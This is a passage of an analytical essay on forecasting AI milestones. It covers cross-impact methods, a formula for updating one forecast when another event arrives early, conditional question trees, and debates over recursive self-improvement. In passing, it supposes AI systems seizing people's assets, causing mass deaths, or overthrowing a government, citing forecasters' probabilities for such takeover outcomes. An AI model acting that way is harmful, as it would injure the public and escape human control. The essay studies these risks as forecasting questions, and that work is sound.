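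The three numbers in the example also determine a fourth, the probability of event 1 without event 2. Event 1 has an overall probability of 0.25, and the futures with event 2 account for 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 of that. Only 0.01 is left for the 60 per cent of futures without event 2, so the probability of event 1 in those futures is under 2 per cent. An expert who answered 0.60 has therefore implied, perhaps without meaning to, that event 1 is nearly impossible without event 2. The highest answer consistent with the starting figures is 0.25/0.40, or 0.625.

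Gordon tests each answer against limits of this kind, but the test misses some contradictions. In the same illustration, event 1 raises the probability of event 2 from 0.40 to 0.50. The first answer implies that both events happen in 24 per cent of futures, and the second implies 0.25 × 0.50, or 12.5 per cent. Each answer passes the test, but as ordinary probabilities they can't both be right. The second would have to be 0.96 to match the first. The contradiction disappears if respondents read the question as "if event 1 happens *first*", which users of the method in the 1970s found they often did. The two answers then describe different futures, but the checks for consistency no longer apply.

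Nobody seems to have shown that the cross-impact method makes forecasts more accurate. Gordon and Hayward tested it on a past decision, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, but they supplied the estimates themselves and already knew the outcome. A quarter of a century later, Gordon wrote that the method assumes conditional probabilities are more accurate than ordinary ones, and that this was "unproved". He also admitted that a list of 40 events requires 1,560 judgements and that experts might fall asleep before finishing. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, by the American think tank fp21, describes a review of foresight methods more broadly, which found little evidence that they work and little interest among practitioners in finding out.

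### How far one arrival should move another forecast

Experts using the cross-impact method have to guess how much one event should change the forecast of another. The error model used earlier to score rankings, in which events share some of their delay, gives a figure by calculation. Suppose event A arrives after a fraction *f* of its forecast wait, and the errors for A and B have correlation *r*. Then:

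new median wait for B = forecast wait for B × *f* to the power *r*

The model uses logarithms of the errors, and its best guess for B's error is *r* times A's error, provided that both errors have the same spread. Converting back from logarithms turns multiplying by *r* into raising to the power *r*. B's wait shrinks in the same proportion as A's if the two events share all their error, and the news about A doesn't change the forecast for B if they share none.

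Suppose a panel expected A in 20 years and B in 30, and A arrives after 10, so *f* is one half. B's median wait, counted from the forecast, is then about 17 years at a correlation of 0.8, 24 years at 0.3 and 30 years at 0.

The forecaster also knows that B hasn't happened yet, so they have to delete the probability that B's forecast gave to the first ten years and find the new median, the year that splits the remainder in half. At a correlation of 0.3, this removes about 8 per cent of the probability and moves the median from 24 years to 26. The calculation uses the log spread of 0.68 from the earlier worked example, narrowed slightly because A's arrival has removed some of the uncertainty.

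| | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's median wait once A arrives at year 10 | 17 | 24 | 30 |
| The same, given that B has not happened by year 10 | 18 | 26 | 31 |
| Median gap between A and B (forecast: 10 years) | 8 | 16 | 21 |

The last row matters most for conditional forecasts. If the correlation is low and A arrives early for reasons that don't affect B, the gap between them gets longer. Someone who reads the original list as "B comes ten years after A" will then expect B too soon.

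If A arrives late, at year 40 instead of year 20, the formula alone puts B's median at year 52, 37 or 30 for the three correlations, and two of those dates have already passed. Given that B has not happened by year 40 either, the medians become 60, 60 and 58. The correlation then hardly affects the median, because 40 years without B already provide most of the information that A's delay could have. It does affect the chance that B has not yet happened when A arrives, which is 74 per cent at a correlation of 0.8 and only 34 per cent at 0.

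The 2016 survey of AI researchers provides a rough test of the formula. The researchers expected a machine to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition after 34 years and to prove publishable theorems after 43. A machine matched the best Putnam students after 9 years. Given that result, the formula would have moved the forecast for theorems from 2059 to 2031 at a correlation of 0.8, or to 2045 at 0.3. Machines proved publishable theorems in 2026, slightly sooner than even a perfect correlation would have suggested.

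In another pair from the same survey, by contrast, assuming any positive correlation makes the forecast worse. AI beat the Atari games after 4 years instead of the predicted 9. At a correlation of 0.3, that would have moved the forecast for a robot that can assemble any LEGO set from 2024 to 2022, but no robot can do it as of December 2026. The formula's accuracy depends on the guess about *r*, and the best guess differed between these two pairs even though the same people forecast both in the same questionnaire.

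The formula also treats A only as evidence about B, leaving out the possibility that A causes B to come sooner. Suppose A is the automation of research and doubles the pace of all further work. At a correlation of 0.3, the 16 years left until B would shrink to 8, in addition to any change from the news about A. If automation speeds up all later events equally, their order stays the same. If it speeds up software but not robotics or clinical trials, which depend on physical work, events from different fields will change places.

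### Trees of questions

In current work on AI, the closest relative of the cross-impact method is the conditional tree, a diagram in which the answer to one question changes the probability of the next. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built such trees for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, in interviews, which events would significantly change their estimates. From the replies they wrote 75 questions precise enough to settle. One was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year.

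Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster should expect their view to change on learning the answer. A question scores low if the event would change forecasts a lot but is almost impossible, or if it is likely but wouldn't change them. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible value.

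| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or movement by 2030 | interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | interviews | 1.68% |
| AI alignment research succeeds | forecasting platforms | 0.28% |
| Machines match human intelligence | forecasting platforms | 0.14% |

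Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. The result is statistically significant, but it is based on eight people's quick judgements about very small probabilities.

Surprisingly, as the bottom row shows, the superforecasters expected to learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from hearing that machines had matched human intelligence. The experts put more weight on questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had aligned their systems with human intentions. The two groups therefore disagreed about the conditional step from capability to harm, and neither group has a track record of forecasting such steps. As questions resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues plan to check whether the forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would.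 That would test whether people predict their own reactions correctly, but not whether those reactions are justified.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus offer a simpler version, in which a user forecasts an event twice, once assuming that another event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, just as only one of the weapons panel's two dates could be.

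No group of forecasters has earned special trust for its conditional judgements either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Those questions were about single events, so they did not test conditional forecasts.

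Forecasters who agree on single events can also disagree about conditional ones. The institute has since been asking panels of experts and superforecasters about AI research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that their figures are usually close but their written explanations differ deeply. Some attribute the boom in data centres to a bubble, for instance. Two people can forecast the same number of data centres in 2030 because one expects a bubble to last that long and the other expects customers to pay for them. If AI share prices collapsed, the first might cut the forecast sharply and the second hardly at all. A survey that collects only dates and quantities can't reveal this difference. Gordon and Helmer regretted in 1964 that they had not pressed harder for reasons, and conditional forecasts depend on reasons more than ordinary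 ones do.

### What comes after automated AI research

People now argue most about the conditional forecast that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve themselves or their successors, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field) will follow soon after.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an early attempt to put numbers on a step of this kind, a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely superintelligence was to follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10 and 75 per cent. The medians were 15 and 90 per cent among participants in a conference on artificial general intelligence, and 5 and 50 per cent among a sample of the most-cited AI researchers.

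The phrase "at some point" makes the answers difficult to use because respondents had to average over different starting points, such as human-level AI that arrived in 2030 through a method nobody had expected and human-level AI that arrived in 2080 after slow work on many fronts. The order of the two milestones was also fixed, because anything that greatly surpasses people in most professions has already matched them. The survey therefore tested only the length of the gap between them.

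The order of stages in a scenario can also follow partly from their definitions. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, AI becomes better than any programmer at writing code, then better than any researcher at AI research, and then better than people at everything, all during 2027. The last stage includes the others by definition, so a reader who sees the stages arrive in that order in the 2030s or 2040s should give the scenario little credit for it. The scenario's more informative claim is that the gaps between stages are a few months long.

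In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about how likely AI is to rapidly speed up its own development. As Erdil describes the process (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed while better AI systems use them more efficiently to build still better ones, and this continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent, and thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate their research completely in 2027.

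An explosion needs automated research first, so Kokotajlo's figure is the chance of automation multiplied by the chance that an explosion follows. If the chance of full automation within three years is 80 per cent, the chance that an explosion follows must be above 62 per cent for the total to exceed 50 per cent. Erdil attributes the disagreement mainly to this second step, for which he finds too little evidence. Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so both men are estimating the second step from how research responds to partial automation.

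Patel (2026) gives a longer chain of reasoning in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Over three months, he came to expect AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in October 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem on the equations that govern fluid flow.

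Patel links mathematics and AI research because both have problems with answers a computer can check. A researcher who proposes a new training recipe can run it and measure whether the model improves. He adds that unglamorous searching is worth more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject while AI companies mostly want whatever works. As evidence that the effect has begun, he cites the evaluation organisation METR. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain.

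The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that current systems prove things but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer about mathematics, but it applies to AI research only if most of the remaining work can be done by search, which is the point in dispute. A system can't try a million of the largest training runs as it can try a million proofs, because each run takes weeks or months and costs a great deal of money.

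Patel's argument also includes a checkable forecast about the order of advances. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a reply to his readers in the same month, he calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because it lacks basic abilities to learn. Yet he expects AI research to be automated within a couple of years. On this view, machines will do the work of the best AI researchers before they can take over an ordinary office job. Most people who ranked the two by how hard they are for humans would have expected the office job to be automated first.

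Some of these forecasts also depend on policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, discusses the view of Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is a status-quo date in the weapons panel's sense. Christiano wants developers to pause, and if they did, nobody could check the forecast. If they carried on and no such system appeared, that would be only weak evidence against a one-in-three forecast. His estimate for a world with a pause would be a useful comparison, since the case for pausing depends on the difference between the two estimates.

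### Whether the order survives a surprise

These claims all depend on trusting an order of events after the dates have gone wrong. That can be reasonable, because a forecaster's reasons for an order are often separate from the reasons for a date. Someone may expect machines to prove theorems before they run laboratories because proofs need no equipment, and that reason is as good in 2026 as it would have been in 2056. If machines prove theorems thirty years early, it is sensible to expect them to run laboratories sooner too, but still second. The 1973 panel on AI products got most of its dates wrong by decades but put 23 of 28 pairs in the right order.

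Researchers have revised their forecasts this way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), between two surveys a year apart the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Counting from 2023, the year of the later survey, the first wait fell from 37 years to 24 and the second from 141 to 93, so each shrank to about 65 per cent of its earlier length. In the updating formula, the respondents behaved as if the correlation between the two errors were almost 1.

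But this is evidence about forecasters' habits, and forecasters can repeat the same mistake. In every survey in the series, they expected machines to do housework before research mathematics, but machines did the mathematics first.

The opposing argument is that a huge error, unlike an ordinary one, suggests that the forecaster's assumptions about the world were wrong. The predicted order came from the same assumptions, so it is also in doubt. If researchers expected AI to become good at mathematics late because they considered it the highest form of human thought, early success in mathematics undermines that way of ranking tasks, and with it the position of every other task they ranked that way.

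In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. With a log spread of 0.68, that corresponds to a median wait of about 12 or 13 years. The event happened within a year of publication. An arrival that early had a probability well below one in a thousand under the error model, so it is more likely that the model, or at least its spread, was wrong. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, so some panel members were presumably much less surprised than the median expert.

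A forecaster can estimate how large a surprise must be to matter. Suppose the forecaster gives 90 per cent credence to the error model, with a log spread of 0.68 and a correlation of 0.8. The other 10 per cent goes to a rival view in which the spread is 1.5 and the errors of different events are unrelated, so the forecast order is little better than chance. When event A arrives, the forecaster updates these credences by Bayes' rule, according to how well its timing fits each view. The last column gives the resulting chance that two later events arrive in the forecast order, if one was forecast to be 1.5 times as far away as the other.

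| A arrives after | Credence in the rival view | Chance that the two later events keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| half the forecast wait | 7% | 81% |
| a quarter | 21% | 78% |
| an eighth | 67% | 66% |
| a twelfth | 91% | 60% |

Both arguments are right, but about surprises of different sizes. An event that arrives in half the expected time is ordinary and slightly strengthens the model behind the order. One that arrives in a twelfth of the expected time greatly weakens it. The turning point depends on the starting credences, which I made up. If I had given the rival view 1 per cent instead of 10, its credence in the last row would be 48 per cent instead of 91.

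Most experts who gave dates for automated AI research a few years ago put it decades away, but the people who now rely on a predicted order of later events expect it within a year or two. If they are right, everyone else will face a surprise as large as those that made the old lists unreliable. An order from a 2016 or 2023 survey would then be a poor guide to what comes next, while one that Patel or Kokotajlo wrote down in 2026 would be more reliable, because they expected automated AI research to arrive.

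Whether a forecast order holds also depends on which tasks are being compared. In the 2016 survey, the Putnam result came after about a quarter of the forecast wait, an error small enough, according to the table, for the order to survive. The order did survive among mathematical tasks, where theorems followed the competition as forecast. It failed between mathematics and tasks such as folding laundry, which researchers had expected sooner but machines still haven't mastered. From the same list, a forecaster could have correctly inferred that publishable theorems would follow a Putnam win, or wrongly inferred that machines would be folding laundry long before one.

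The first statement has a mechanism behind it, while the second had only two dates. Competition problems and research theorems both have proofs that a computer can check, so a system that improves at one by practising will probably improve at the other. Patel's step from mathematics to AI research also has a mechanism, so it deserves more weight than a pair of survey medians, although the mechanism may apply to only part of AI research. The further step from AI research to every other field relies on a different mechanism, that sufficiently able researchers can solve whatever has held robots back, and the record on robots does not yet support it.

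Erdil's predictions for 2027 will provide an early test of one predicted order. He expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. If robots can fold laundry by the end of that year and people still run the AI laboratories, Erdil's order will have held for its first pair. If AI runs the laboratories but robots still can't fold laundry, Erdil will have repeated the mistake of many earlier forecasters, who expected housework to be automated too early.
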